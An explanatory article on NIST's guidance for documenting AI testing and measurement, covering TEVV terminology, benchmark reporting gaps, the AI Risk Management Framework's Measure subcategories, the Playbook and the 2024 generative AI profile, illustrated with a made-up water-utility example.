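# NIST Guidance on Documenting AI Testing and Measurement

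## What NIST does, and what a record of an AI test should contain

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, is the United States government's measurement laboratory. Congress set it up in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Besides calibrating instruments and supplying reference materials, NIST measures how well software works. According to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*, it began with automated fingerprint matching in the late 1960s and has since carried out hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems. It also writes guidance for others who test such systems, including on what to record about a test so that people who did not run it can judge the result.

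NIST cannot order anyone to follow this guidance, fine a company for a badly documented test, or hold back a product. In her 2023 testimony to Congress, *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Elham Tabassi called NIST a "non-regulatory agency" and described its main AI framework as voluntary. "Congress likes NIST because NIST doesn't issue regulations," said Thomas Leithauser, a legal analyst quoted by News From The States.

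NIST's center for evaluating advanced AI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the plan to turn the institute into CAISI, under President Trump's direction (NIST, 2025). The newest name appears on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the center wrote with two federal security agencies, NSA and CISA. According to NIST's description of its duties, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests their systems for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helps write guidelines.

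In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI), so SI in a NIST title means AI. AI developers usually use the term for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out. NIST has also changed the wording of older web pages, which now describe fingerprint matchers from the 1960s as SI.

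### Guidelines, standards, regulations and contract terms

NIST's AI guidance is advice that organizations may adopt in full, adopt in part or ignore. NIST tells readers of the Playbook, a collection of suggestions that accompanies its AI framework, to borrow "as many – or as few" as apply to them.

A voluntary consensus standard is a text that interested experts agree on in an open process, usually under a private standards body. It often contains definite requirements, so an assessor can check whether a product or an organization conforms, meaning that it meets all of them. A company breaks no law by ignoring the standard. NIST's *Key Federal Law and Policy Documents* explains that the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act directs federal agencies, when they write their own rules, to adopt voluntary consensus standards where they can and avoid creating separate government ones.

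A regulation is a rule that a government body issues under powers that a legislature gave it. It binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, while a contract term binds only the parties to the contract.

A voluntary standard can become binding. IACET (2026), an accreditor of training providers, describes two common ways this happens. A regulation can refer to the standard, sometimes to one particular edition, or a customer can write it into a contract. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, notes that an agency may also accept a standard as one permitted way of complying with a regulation. If an agency treats the standard as advisory only, a firm can follow it fully and still violate the regulation. For example, if a city buys a chatbot under a contract that requires the seller to document its tests as a certain NIST guideline recommends, the contract obliges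 that seller to follow the guideline, which remains voluntary for sellers without such a contract.

### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

NIST uses the term test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for the activities that check whether an AI system works as claimed and suits its use. NIST's *Outline* (2025), its plan for a general standard on AI testing, distinguishes the four words, which are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. For example, all four activities apply when a water company wants a program that reads the number from customers' photographs of their water meters.

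Evaluation, the broadest term, means using a clear and documented method to determine how far something meets a documented set of criteria. The result can be in numbers or in words. The water company evaluates two sellers' programs when it compares their accuracy and speed and asks its billing staff which one they found easier to correct.

Testing is one of many methods of evaluation. The tester measures defined characteristics using what NIST calls a "specified, repeatable, measurable, achievable, and relevant procedure". Here the company might run the program on 1,000 photographs whose true readings it already knows and count the exact matches. Asking the billing staff for their opinion would also be evaluation, but not testing.

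Verifying a system means checking whether it meets the specification its developers built it from. If the company ordered a program that reads at least 98% of sharp, well-lit photographs correctly and answers within two seconds, the seller verifies the program by testing whether it meets both requirements.

Validation means evaluating a system against its intended use, so the evaluator has to know who will use it and in what circumstances, which the seller may not know. The company validates the program by trying it on the photographs customers actually send, including dark and partly obstructed ones. The program can pass verification and still fail validation, because the specification covered only sharp photographs.

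Testing can therefore serve verification or validation, depending on the photographs and the question. NIST took its wording for verification and validation from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management, and based its account of testing on the ISO 17000 family of standards on assessing conformity.

NIST has not settled these definitions. In 2025 it asked reviewers of the outline whether its map of the concepts was consistent and sufficient. A year later, its announcement of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) listed the definitions of the four terms first among the topics for comment. Usage is even looser outside NIST. Machine-learning engineers use "test data" for any inputs they kept out of training, which NIST considers harmless. NIST is more concerned about "red teaming", roughly attacking a system to find its weaknesses, because people in AI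 use the term in ways that conflict with each other and with its use in other fields.

### What a bare score leaves out

Many published results for AI models come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, so running one is testing in NIST's narrow sense. A reader who had no part in the test may want to repeat it, or at least to know how much to believe a claim such as "the model scores 80% on this benchmark".

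The reader first has to find out which model was tested. Developers release several versions under similar names, and *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that may appear in different places as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The test date matters too, since some systems change after release. Benchmark names are just as inexact. *Evaluation Cards* traces a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH", a well-known set of mathematics problems, to the model's accuracy on the advanced part of a variant named MATH-500, so a reader who ran the full benchmark would have measured something else.

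The record should also include the conditions of the test. The wording of the prompt, the limit on answer length, and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is) can all change the answers. Giving a model a calculator changes the task. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the evaluator also has to choose the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) and the sandbox (the closed computer environment in which the agent works). NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, lists both among the extra considerations for agents.

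Scoring also involves choices. If the answer key has "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a program that compares characters will mark the answer wrong, though a human grader would accept it. Some evaluators use a second AI model as the grader, but it also makes mistakes. If a model gets 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions right and the software crashes on 10 others, the evaluator can report 80% by counting the crashes as failures, or 89% (80 out of 90) by dropping them. Either choice is defensible, but only if the evaluator discloses it, and the same is true of taking the best of five attempts at each question.

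The number of questions also limits how precise the score is. If the questions are independent, a proportion *p* measured on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points and an approximate 95% interval of 72% to 88%. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%. Another model that scores 84% may be no better if the test has 100 questions, but is probably better if it has 1,000.

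Readers will also want to know who ran the test. A developer benefits from a good result but can examine parts of the system that nobody else can reach. An outside tester may have had only the public product with its safety filters on, so a refusal may reflect the filter more than what the model can do.

Even a perfectly run test supports only some conclusions. NIST warns that developers and others often claim a model has an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, when the benchmark measured its accuracy on math problems. Researchers call this a question of construct validity, meaning whether the test measures what the claim is about. If the problems and their answers were in the model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization rather than reasoning.

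### The record checklist

Eight items cover these gaps:

1. The exact model, its version and the date of the test.
2. The test items used, including any subset of a larger benchmark.
3. The prompts, the tools available to the model and the settings.
4. The scoring rule, and who or what did the grading.
5. The number of runs, and anything that the evaluator excluded.
6. The score together with its uncertainty.
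7. Who carried out the test, and what access they had to the system.
8. The limits on what the result shows.

The checklist is this reference's own tool for comparing NIST's documents, and NIST has not endorsed it. It rests mainly on work by Reuel and colleagues, who screened 748 papers on AI evaluation, extracted 730 recommendations from the 52 they kept, and then interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Their reporting scheme is much longer than the checklist and includes the model's identity, the exact part of the benchmark behind a score, the settings, and the relation between tester and developer. Items 6 and 8 also rest on NIST's outline, in which NIST cautions that many findings about AI systems will be probabilistic and that recipients need to understand them as such. NIST considers documentation especially important when an evaluator passes results to another party.

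The eight items leave a good deal out. Reuel and colleagues, for instance, also ask about pilot runs and about plans that evaluators registered before they began. A bad test can have a complete record, but the record gives readers the means to notice its flaws. Some secrecy is reasonable, because if an evaluator publishes every question, developers can train on them and the benchmark soon stops being useful. Item 2 therefore does not require publication. An evaluator can instead identify a private set of questions by its version and size, describe how people wrote them, and show a few samples. In an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system, the tasks given to participants take the place of the test questions.

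### NIST's document labels

The weight of a NIST document depends partly on its stage. A final document has a plain series number, such as NIST AI 600-1 for the 2024 generative AI profile. (A profile adapts a general framework to one technology, sector or use.) An initial public draft, the first version that NIST releases for comment, has "ipd" added to its number. The public had 60 days to comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and has 90 days, until February 22, 2027, to comment on its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). After the comment period, NIST may finalize a draft, revise it or let it lapse. NIST first released its guidance on the misuse of AI models on July 26, 2024, and issued a second public draft ("2pd") in January 2025.

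A zero draft is a proposal for a standard that NIST writes and then hands to a private standards body. NIST intends to send its zero draft on testing to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the international subcommittee on AI standards. If the committee and the subcommittee both take it up, the usual consensus process will decide what happens to the text, and NIST will have no more influence than any ordinary contributor. NIST released an outline of the draft on July 29, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed nothing further for it.

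A text can have both labels, because "zero draft" refers to its intended destination and "initial public draft" refers to its stage of drafting. NIST's templates for public documentation of AI models and datasets have both labels.

| Date | Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI 100-1) | Final |
| July 2024 | Generative AI profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Final |
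| July 2024 | *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) | Second public draft, January 2025 |
| July 2025 | Proposed standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Outline of a zero draft |
| January 2026 | *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) | Initial public draft |
| February 2026 | *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3) | Final |
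| July 2026 | *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* | Zero draft, initial public draft |
| August 2026 | *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2) | Initial public draft |
| November 2026 | *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801) | Initial public draft, open for comment |

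## 2020 to 2023: the AI Risk Management Framework and its Measure function

Congress told NIST to write a framework for AI risk in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. The mandate, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, gave NIST's director two years to "work to develop" a voluntary framework with other agencies and private organizations. It also required the director to update the framework periodically.

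Congress required the framework to include case studies and common definitions of properties such as transparency, fairness and validation, and to incorporate voluntary consensus standards. The framework also had to provide "methodologies, procedures and processes" for assessing whether AI systems are trustworthy. NIST could not require anyone to use specific information technology products or services, but the mandate does not stop it from recommending a particular way to run or record a test.

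The same provision allows NIST to support best practices for documenting models, including their testing processes and results. It also gave the director one year to develop best practices for describing training datasets. Congress authorized $64 million for all this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025.

NIST gathered opinions through a formal request for information, three workshops, a concept paper and two drafts. It released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, according to the project's main web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework applies to any machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it covers credit-scoring models as well as chatbots.

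### Four functions and 72 outcomes

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets policies, assigns responsibilities and builds a culture in which staff take risk seriously. Under Map, it works out what the system is for, who will use it, whom it may affect and what could go wrong. Under Measure, it tests the system and tracks the risks identified under Map. Under Manage, it decides which risks to deal with first, whether to go ahead with the system, and how to respond when something fails.

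NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories. Measure has 22 of the 72 subcategories, more than any other function. Each subcategory describes the outcome of completed work. For example, MEASURE 2.1 says, "Test sets, metrics, and details about the tools used during TEVV are documented." It does not specify the documentation's length, format or audience. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that organizations may choose among the subcategories.

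The four categories of Measure cover choosing methods and metrics, evaluating AI systems, tracking risks over time, and gathering feedback on how well the measurements work.

| Subcategory | What the organization does | What it documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Selects metrics, starting with the most significant risks | Risks or characteristics it will not or cannot measure |
| 1.2 | Regularly reassesses its metrics and existing controls | – |
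| 1.3 | Involves independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers | – |
| 2.1 | Keeps a record of its test materials | Test sets, metrics and details about the tools |
| 2.2 | Follows the rules on human subjects and uses representative participants | – |
| 2.3 | Measures performance in conditions similar to deployment | The measures |
| 2.4 | Monitors the system in production | – |
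| 2.5 | Demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable | Limits on generalizing beyond the conditions of development |
| 2.6 | Evaluates safety regularly and demonstrates that the system can fail safely | – |
| 2.7 | Evaluates security and resilience | The evaluation |
| 2.8 | Examines risks to transparency and accountability | The examination |
| 2.9 | Explains and validates the model, and interprets its output in context | The model |
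| 2.10 | Examines privacy risk | The examination |
| 2.11 | Evaluates fairness and bias | The results |
| 2.12 | Assesses the environmental impact of training and managing models | The assessment |
| 2.13 | Evaluates whether its TEVV metrics and processes are effective | The evaluation |
| 3.1 | Identifies and tracks existing, unanticipated and emergent risks | Has documentation "in place" for this purpose |
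| 3.2 | Considers ways to track risks that are hard to measure | – |
| 3.3 | Lets users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes | – |
| 4.1 | Connects its measurement approaches to the deployment context, with advice from experts and users | The approaches |
| 4.2 | Uses expert input to check that the system performs consistently as intended | The results |
| 4.3 | Identifies measurable improvements or declines from consultations and field data | The improvements or declines |

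Fourteen of the 22 subcategories call for the organization to document something specific. MEASURE 3.1 is a borderline case because it mentions documentation only as one means of tracking risks. The other seven do not call for documentation. One of them, MEASURE 2.6, requires the organization to demonstrate that its system is safe but does not mention a written record of the demonstration.

### The subcategories closest to a test record

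Under MEASURE 1.1, an organization lists what it did not measure. The water company, for example, may have no way of measuring how many customers would notice a wrong meter reading on their bill. It would write this down so that later readers don't take the missing figure to mean the risk is low. NIST wants these gaps "properly documented" but does not define "properly".

MEASURE 1.3 covers who assesses the system. It is easy to satisfy because its "and/or" wording lets a colleague from another team count as much as an outside laboratory. An organization consults users, outside experts and affected communities only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". In an appendix, NIST describes a stricter ideal, in which the people who verify and validate a system are different from those who test and evaluate it. MEASURE 1.3 does not call for a record of who the assessors were or what access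 they had, so two companies whose assessors differ greatly in independence could both report that they meet it.

In MEASURE 2.1, "tools used during TEVV" are the evaluator's own instruments, such as scoring software, not the calculator or web browser that a model may use during the test. The subcategory does not cover results, although NIST asks for them in others, such as MEASURE 2.11 on fairness.

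MEASURE 2.3 covers testing AI systems under conditions similar to those of deployment. An organization can measure performance "qualitatively or quantitatively", so a structured report from billing staff might be as acceptable as an error rate. It then documents its "measures", which could mean the metrics it chose or the values it obtained. NIST does not say how similar the conditions must be.

Under MEASURE 2.5, the organization has to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, then document how far the evidence applies beyond the conditions of development. If the seller of the water company's program developed it on photographs of two meter models, the seller should state that its results may not hold for a third model. This subcategory is the closest to item 8 of the record checklist, which covers the limits on what a result shows.

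In MEASURE 2.13, NIST asks organizations to evaluate the metrics and processes they use for testing. Suppose the water company counts a reading as correct only if every digit matches. A mistake in the last digit then lowers the program's score as much as a mistake in the first, although only a mistake in the first would produce an enormous bill. Someone evaluating the metric would notice this and perhaps add a measure of the size of the errors. The eight checklist items do not include such a review.

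### What the Playbook adds

For each subcategory, the Playbook gives a short explanation, suggested actions, questions that organizations "can document", and further reading. Its *Measure* section is much more concrete than the framework in some places and barely more concrete in others.

NIST's suggestions for MEASURE 2.1 are limited. It advises organizations to use existing good practice, such as datasheets for datasets and model cards, which are structured descriptions of datasets and models, and to check regularly whether their documentation tools work. One of the two questions is to what extent the organization has documented the system's "development, testing methodology, metrics, and performance outcomes". The other is how often it should check that the system is still accurate and unbiased. Neither question specifies the fields an engineer should put in a test report, though the first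 adds outcomes to the materials that MEASURE 2.1 mentions.

The advice on MEASURE 2.5 would help an evaluator more. It includes documenting how the organization assesses construct validity, internal validity (whether some other factor could explain the result) and external validity (whether the result holds beyond the training conditions).

NIST also suggests that organizations "assess and document system variance" and names confidence intervals, standard errors and bootstrapping (resampling the data many times to see how much the score changes) as ways to do it. Its questions for organizations include what testing, if any, they have done to find errors and limitations, and how often they should recheck the system.

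The Playbook fills some gaps in the framework's wording by suggesting records that several subcategories do not require. For 1.1, it suggests recording why the organization did not measure a risk and which metrics it considered but did not use. A reader can then see whether the evaluator had a choice of scores and reported only one. For 1.3, NIST recommends checking whether testers have enough independence and resources, and whether their incentives favor finding problems. For 2.3, it suggests documenting the differences between the test setting and the real one, and for 2.6, the range of conditions in which the system has failed safely.

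The documentation questions are less precise, and NIST reuses many of them. The question about how often to check the system appears under at least five subcategories of Measure. Many questions begin with "to what extent", which encourages organizations to describe themselves rather than give a fact that someone else could verify.

### Two records of the same test

A made-up example shows how much two records of the same test can differ under MEASURE 2.1. The seller of the meter-reading program built it on a general AI model, which receives each photograph with a written instruction. The seller tests the program once and could describe the test in two ways. The thin record has three entries: "Test set: internal meter photographs. Accuracy: 96%. Tool: MeterCheck." The right-hand column below lists the contents of the full record.

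| Checklist item | Thin record | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model, version, date | Missing | Version 3.2 of the program and the exact name of the underlying model; tested on March 11 |
| 2. Test items | Partial: a description without size or version | Set B-4, 1,040 photographs drawn at random from those customers sent in January |
| 3. Prompts, tools, settings | Missing | Full text of the instruction; no tools; temperature 0 |
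| 4. Scoring rule and grader | Partial: "accuracy" and the name of the software | Every digit must match; MeterCheck 1.4 compares the output with a reading on which two clerks agreed |
| 5. Runs and exclusions | Missing | One run; 40 photographs excluded because the clerks disagreed |
| 6. Score and uncertainty | Partial: score only | 960 of 1,000 correct, or 96%; 95% interval from 94.8% to 97.2% |
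| 7. Tester and access | Missing | The seller's quality team, which did not build the program and had full access to it |
| 8. Limits | Missing | Two meter models, winter photographs only |
| **Result** | **0 complete, 3 partial, 5 missing** | **8 complete** |

The seller can claim that either record meets MEASURE 2.1, because both identify a test set, a metric and a tool. A strict reader might object that a tool's name is not a "detail" about it, but the seller could answer the objection by adding a version number.

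The water company can calculate from the full record that the program read 92.3% of all 1,040 photographs correctly if the 40 excluded photographs count as failures. It can also see that it should test the program on its other meter models before buying. The thin record gives the company no reason to make that calculation or run those tests.

The rest of Measure would fill only some of the gaps in the thin record. If the seller also claimed to meet 2.5, it would have to write down the limits of its result, which would fill item 8. Items 1, 3 and 5 would stay empty, because none of the 22 subcategories mentions the version of the model, the date of the test, the prompts, the settings, the number of runs or the exclusions. NIST mentions uncertainty only in the introduction to the function, where it says that testing should come with "associated measures of uncertainty" and formal reporting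 of results.

NIST is stricter in the framework's chapter on trustworthiness, where it says developers should always pair accuracy measurements with a clearly defined, realistic test set and details of the method, and include these in the documentation. The thin record clearly does not follow that advice. But the passage is explanatory text, not a numbered subcategory, so a company that checks itself against the list of subcategories could easily miss it.

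### The dispute over outcome statements

NIST left methods out because it wrote the framework for organizations of every size and in every sector, and how serious an error is can depend on the sector. A false alarm from a spam filter, for example, does less harm than one from a cancer screening program. In its overview of AI measurement, NIST notes that how to evaluate even a single component can change with the context in which the system operates.

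The other reason NIST did not require a particular metric is that the science was immature. The framework lists the "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods" among the obstacles to managing AI risk. NIST warns that metrics can oversimplify, that people can game them, and that they may reflect factors unrelated to the harm. Requiring one metric in 2023 might have locked in a poor one. NIST has kept to this policy. It encourages organizations to select what suits them from its *Metrology Center*, an online collection of measurement methods and tools, and does not endorse any item listed there.

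The objection is that nobody can audit an outcome statement of this kind. An auditor compares evidence with a criterion, and if both of the seller's records satisfy the criterion, the buyer learns almost nothing from a finding that the seller "meets MEASURE 2.1". Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the AI company Moveworks, told a House committee that NIST's guidance has "a lot of recommendations that we actually follow", according to News From The States. Shah may well be right, but a listener could not tell which recommendations the company follows, or how thoroughly.

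Civil-society groups raised related complaints. In comments on the framework's second draft, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for "more substantial guidance" on whether to build or deploy an AI system at all. It also wanted NIST to address competing incentives, including organizations' desire for profits. These incentives strengthen the case against loose wording, because the company that decides what counts as "documented" often gains from a good score.

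Defenders of the framework can reply that the checkable material is in the Playbook. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), partly supports this. It extracts the actionable instructions for Measure, such as reporting how often bugs occur and how long repairs take, or breaking results down by race, age and gender. An auditor could check whether a company had done these things, but the company must first have promised to do them, because the Playbook is as optional as the framework.

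The framework also lets an organization make such a promise by writing a Target Profile, which sets out the outcomes it wants to reach. The organization can compare this with a Current Profile of what it does now. If the seller's Target Profile requires every test report to include the model version and all exclusions, an auditor has a definite requirement to check the reports against. But NIST doesn't prescribe a template for profiles, so the seller can choose a low standard.

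The argument that the science was immature justifies only some of NIST's omissions. Experts who disagree about how to measure fairness can still agree that evaluators should report which version of the system they measured, when they measured it, and which cases they dropped. The law also allowed NIST to recommend these details, since Congress had asked for methodologies and procedures and ruled out only compulsory ones. NIST's wish to cover every kind of AI is a better reason for omitting some items, such as prompts, which a credit-scoring model doesn't have. But it doesn't explain why NIST omitted versions, dates and exclusions, which apply to almost any test.

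### The revision in progress

Version 1.0 is still the current text. NIST says in a notice on the web edition of its *Executive Summary* (2023) that "a revised version is in progress", but it had not published a draft by August 2026. The notice cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

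NIST has not announced any changes to Measure. A literal reading of the instruction would leave the 22 subcategories unchanged, because none of them uses those terms. A broader reading could affect MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact, and perhaps 2.11, on fairness and bias. The Playbook is more likely to be affected, because its guidance on MEASURE 2.3 recommends a "demographically diverse" internal team. NIST plans to update the Playbook once the framework is finished.

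The revision comes ahead of NIST's timetable, which called for a formal review with the AI community by 2028. A minor revision would become version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0. NIST has also extended the framework through profiles, publishing one for generative AI in 2024 and releasing a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026.

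## 2024: the generative AI profile

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video on request. The best known are chatbots built on large language models, which write by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. NIST published its framework two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that made generative AI popular. The framework applies to generative systems too, but they are harder to test than a program that reads water meters.

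Suppose the water company wants a chatbot to answer questions about bills. The meter-reading program returned a number that was either right or wrong, but the chatbot writes a paragraph that may give the correct amount and also state a late-fee rule that doesn't exist. Its answer may also change when a customer rephrases the question. The company has to define what counts as an error before it can measure how often the chatbot makes one.

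The same underlying model may write computer code for one business and legal letters for another. Its developer can't test it in conditions similar to deployment, as MEASURE 2.3 recommends, because the model has thousands of different deployments. The water company knows its customers but did not build the model. It probably doesn't know what data the model was trained on either, since most developers do not disclose this, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). If the chatbot gives a wrong answer, the fault may lie in the model, the company's own documents or a third firm's software.

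That profile, numbered NIST AI 600-1, originated in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST develop a generative AI companion to the framework. It also directed NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, create benchmarks for AI capabilities and help provide places to test them.

NIST based the profile on the work of a public working group, responses to a request for information, and comments on a draft released on April 29, 2024. It published the final version on July 26. The working group concentrated on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance (the origin and history of a piece of content). The focus on provenance strongly influenced the profile, in which 17 of the 72 actions for Measure mention it.

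### Twelve risks and 212 suggested actions

The profile begins with twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False statements made with confidence, often called hallucinations |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and advice on self-harm or crime |
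| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorized use of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Harm from the heavy use of computing power |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and overly uniform output |
| Human-AI configuration | Too much trust in a system, too little trust, or emotional attachment to it |
| Information integrity | Large-scale misinformation and disinformation |
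| Information security | Easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Third-party data and software that nobody has vetted or can trace |

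NIST limited the list to risks for which it saw empirical evidence in 2024 and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

The rest of the main text consists of suggested actions: 58 for Govern, 39 for Map, 72 for Measure and 43 for Manage. Each has an identifier, such as MS-2.8-002. "MS" stands for Measure (the other prefixes are GV, MP and MG), "2.8" is the framework's subcategory on transparency and accountability, and "002" marks the second action under it. This action is to document the instructions an organization gives to data annotators, who label data by hand, or to red-teamers. A tag links it to the risk "human-AI configuration", and a line below the actions for 2.8 lists the kinds of work they concern, including TEVV.

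With these identifiers, a contract or an audit report can cite an exact suggestion, such as MS-2.8-002. The Playbook's suggestions are harder to cite because they are unnumbered bullet points.

The actions cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories, including 16 of the 22 in Measure. The profile has no actions for MEASURE 2.1, the subcategory closest to a test record, which covers recording test sets, metrics and tools. NIST says it concentrated on the working group's four topics and may add other subcategories later. It also encourages organizations to keep applying the framework and the Playbook to generative AI, so MEASURE 2.1 remains in place with its 2023 wording.

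### Advice on testing before release

In an appendix, NIST warns that current pre-release tests of generative AI may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to how people will use the system. For example, passing an exam written for humans, such as an intelligence test or a professional licensing exam, does not guarantee that a model is valid or reliable in that field. In the corresponding action, MS-2.5-001, NIST advises organizations not to extrapolate from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments".

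Jailbreaking, or wording prompts to get around a model's restrictions, has a similar weakness as a test. One successful jailbreak proves that a flaw exists, but it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users will run into it.

Benchmarks are more systematic, but their answer keys can contain errors, and their questions may have been in the model's training data. They also leave a gap between performance in the laboratory and in real use. NIST expects this gap to be wider for generative AI because its output is sensitive to the wording of the prompt and people use it in so many settings. Benchmarks can't measure effects that build up over years or across an economy.

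To supplement such tests, NIST recommends what it calls structured public feedback, which takes three main forms:

- **Participatory engagement** means asking users and affected communities for their views through focus groups, small studies or surveys, usually early in development.
- **Field testing** means watching how people use and interpret the system's output in conditions that simulate deployment.
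- **AI red-teaming** is a structured search for flaws, often in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation.

The water company could use all three on its chatbot. It could ask a dozen customers what they want from it, have 500 others use it with sample bills and count how many it misinforms, and hire people to trick it into revealing a stranger's address. Only the field test would estimate how often something goes wrong in normal use. NIST notes that field tests with large groups can estimate the likelihood of a risk.

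NIST describes several kinds of red team. Members of the public bring varied experience and tend to be more effective in large groups. Specialists, in medicine or cybersecurity for example, can look for flaws others would miss. If specialists are scarce, they can check or improve prompts written by members of the public. A team can also combine people with a generative AI system, which may cost less than using people alone. The quality of the findings depends on the team's expertise, and NIST wants organizations to analyze the findings further before acting on them. In MS-1.3-003, NIST also asks organizations to check that the people running such an exercise are not directly involved in developing the same model.

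But NIST does not say how large a red team should be, how long it should work or what its report should contain. It has provided more help with tools and trials. On the day it published the profile, NIST released Dioptra, free software for measuring how certain attacks degrade an AI system, which the profile suggests using (MS-2.3-004). NIST launched the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program in May 2024, and says its pilot evaluation combined data from human testers and expert annotators.

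### Actions that ask for records

Fifteen of the 72 Measure actions use the word "document", "documentation" or "record". The six below are the most useful for judging a test.

| Action | What the organization records | Checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| MS-1.1-009 | Risks it cannot measure quantitatively, and why | 8, in part |
| MS-2.5-002 | How far it used human knowledge to improve performance, for example through fine-tuning (further training), document retrieval or content moderation | 3, in part |
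| MS-2.8-002 | Its instructions to data annotators or red-teamers | 2 and 4, in part |
| MS-2.9-002 | Details of the model, including its architecture, evaluation data and limitations | 2 and 8, in part |
| MS-2.11-001 | Assumptions and limitations of the benchmarks it uses for bias, including overlap between test and training data | 8 |
| MS-2.13-001 | Biases or statistical variance in its metrics and human feedback | 6, in part |

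Most of these matches are partial. If annotators grade a chatbot's answers, their instructions are the scoring rule, which is half of item 4, but MS-2.8-002 does not cover grading by a program or a second AI model. A red team's instructions take the place of test questions, so they belong under item 2. MS-2.13-001 covers the uncertainty in item 6 but not the score. MG-1.3-001, under Manage, calls for a record of measurement results, but only for risks the organization considers tolerable.

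None of the 212 actions covers item 5 (the number of runs and the exclusions) or item 7 (the identity of the testers and their access to the system). NIST advises on who should test, as in MS-1.3-003, but an organization can follow that advice without telling readers who the testers were. The profile also barely covers item 1. GV-1.6-003 suggests listing the versions of underlying models in an organization's inventory of AI systems, but this inventory is separate from its test reports, and no action calls for the date of a test. The profile also omits the exact prompts and settings such as temperature, which are the parts of item 3 that matter most for a language model.

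Two actions outside the Measure function would help an organization that already keeps good records. The organization documents its measurement plans under MP-1.1-003, so a reader could compare them with what it later reported. It adopts a policy for retaining the history of its TEVV work under GV-1.5-003, but the policy can preserve only what the organization wrote down, and NIST doesn't suggest how long to keep it.

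### More specific, or only longer?

The Playbook and the profile can be compared directly on MEASURE 2.5, the framework's sentence on validity and reliability, because both expand on it. The profile adds six actions. Organizations should avoid anecdotal evidence, document the use of human knowledge, check the sources that a system cites, record where its interface makes it seem human, verify where training and test data came from, and regularly review its safeguards.

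The advice is more specific to generative AI. NIST had no reason to mention citations in a text covering every kind of system, since some, such as credit-scoring models, don't cite sources. But only two of the six actions involve a record, and neither record contains a test result.

The Playbook is more exact about measurement. It covers confidence intervals and the different forms of validity, and it suggests that organizations define the operating conditions under which they will validate a system. It also suggests documenting the assumptions behind any proxy for something that can't be observed directly, such as honesty.

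The profile leaves organizations a lot of room in how they carry out and report its actions. Under NIST's wording of MS-2.5-003, on checking citations, the water company could read ten of its chatbot's answers, find nothing wrong and truthfully report that it had carried out the action. It could also satisfy the wording with a far more informative report, by drawing 300 answers at random, checking every reference to its price list and reporting that 12 answers, or 4%, contained a false reference, with a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 6.2%.

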